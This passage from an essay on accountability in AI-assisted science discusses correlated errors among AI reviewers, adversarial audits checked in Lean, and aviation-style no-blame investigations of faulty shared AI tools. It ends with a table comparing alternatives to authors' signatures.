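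Such overlap seems to be common. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% of errors get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 12% do when the second reviewer misses 60% of what the first missed. A third reviewer of the same kind may then add little.

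Using models from different companies helps somewhat, and Browning and colleagues used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's. A better approach is to give the reviewer a task whose result doesn't depend on its own judgement. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) describes asking an agent to attack the Lean code by proving something stronger than the team thought possible, or by finding a counterexample to one of the published results they relied on. Lean could check any proof the agent produced, so nobody had to trust the agent's opinion. The audits found one published statement that was wrong and another that the code had misstated. For a chemist's paper, the equivalent would be to ask a reviewing agent for a short program that reproduces the suspected error from the raw data.

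AI review suits fields where authors share their data and code. A reviewing agent with only the finished paper can catch a contradiction between two tables, but it can't find measurements that aren't in the paper. Someone also has to read the agent's reports and decide what to do about them.

### Investigation without blame

Under international rules, investigators of an airliner crash work only to prevent another one and may not apportion blame or liability. In the US, lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a damages suit. Pilots who promptly report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system also usually escape a penalty, unless the mistake was deliberate or criminal. After Air France Flight 447 crashed, the French investigators recommended that pilots practice more hand flying at high altitude, which did more for future passengers than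 blaming the dead crew could have.

Science could use something similar for errors that come from shared tools. If the chemist's agent discarded good measurements because of a default setting, other laboratories with the same agent probably have the same problem. A retraction would correct one paper, but an investigator with access to the company's records could find out which versions had the setting and warn everyone who used them.

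The chemist would also be more willing to report the problem to such an investigator than to a misconduct committee. But protection from blame can't extend to people who invent data or ignore a known risk, because that would encourage such behavior. Aviation deals with this by leaving punishment to other bodies, and universities could keep handling misconduct separately.

Aviation investigators can demand wreckage, recordings and maintenance logs, and a scientific body would need equivalent powers over AI companies. It would also have to choose its cases, because a full investigation might take a year. That makes sense for a faulty agent that hundreds of laboratories use, or for a trial that harmed patients, but not for one bad reference.

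### Which parts of a signature each one replaces

| Alternative | Explaining | Correcting | Deterring | Compensating | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Little | Catches faulty steps before publication | Little | No | Mathematics, cryptography, software |
| Process records | What was done, not why the claim is true | Helps to trace errors | Some, if people read them | No | Data analysis, simulation |
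| Random audit and replication | Little | Only the claims in the sample | Yes, if the expected penalty is large enough | No | Large numbers of similar claims that are cheap to rerun |
| Guarantor, insurance or bond | Only through its staff | Gives a reason to correct | Yes, if failures come to light | Yes | Drug trials, engineering, licensed technology |
| Error bounties and AI review | What is wrong with a claim | Yes, if someone acts on the reports | Some | No | Fields with open data and code |
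| No-blame investigation | How an error happened | Yes, across many papers | Little | No | Shared AI tools, clinical research |

Of the six alternatives, only a guarantor compensates anyone, and none reliably supplies a person who can explain why a claim is true. A journal could still have each signature cover much less than it does now. For a theorem with a Lean proof, one mathematician could sign for the formal statement and another for the search of earlier literature. For the chemist's paper, the chemist could sign for the rules on excluding data, a statistician for a rerun of the logged analysis, and the university for any compensation.
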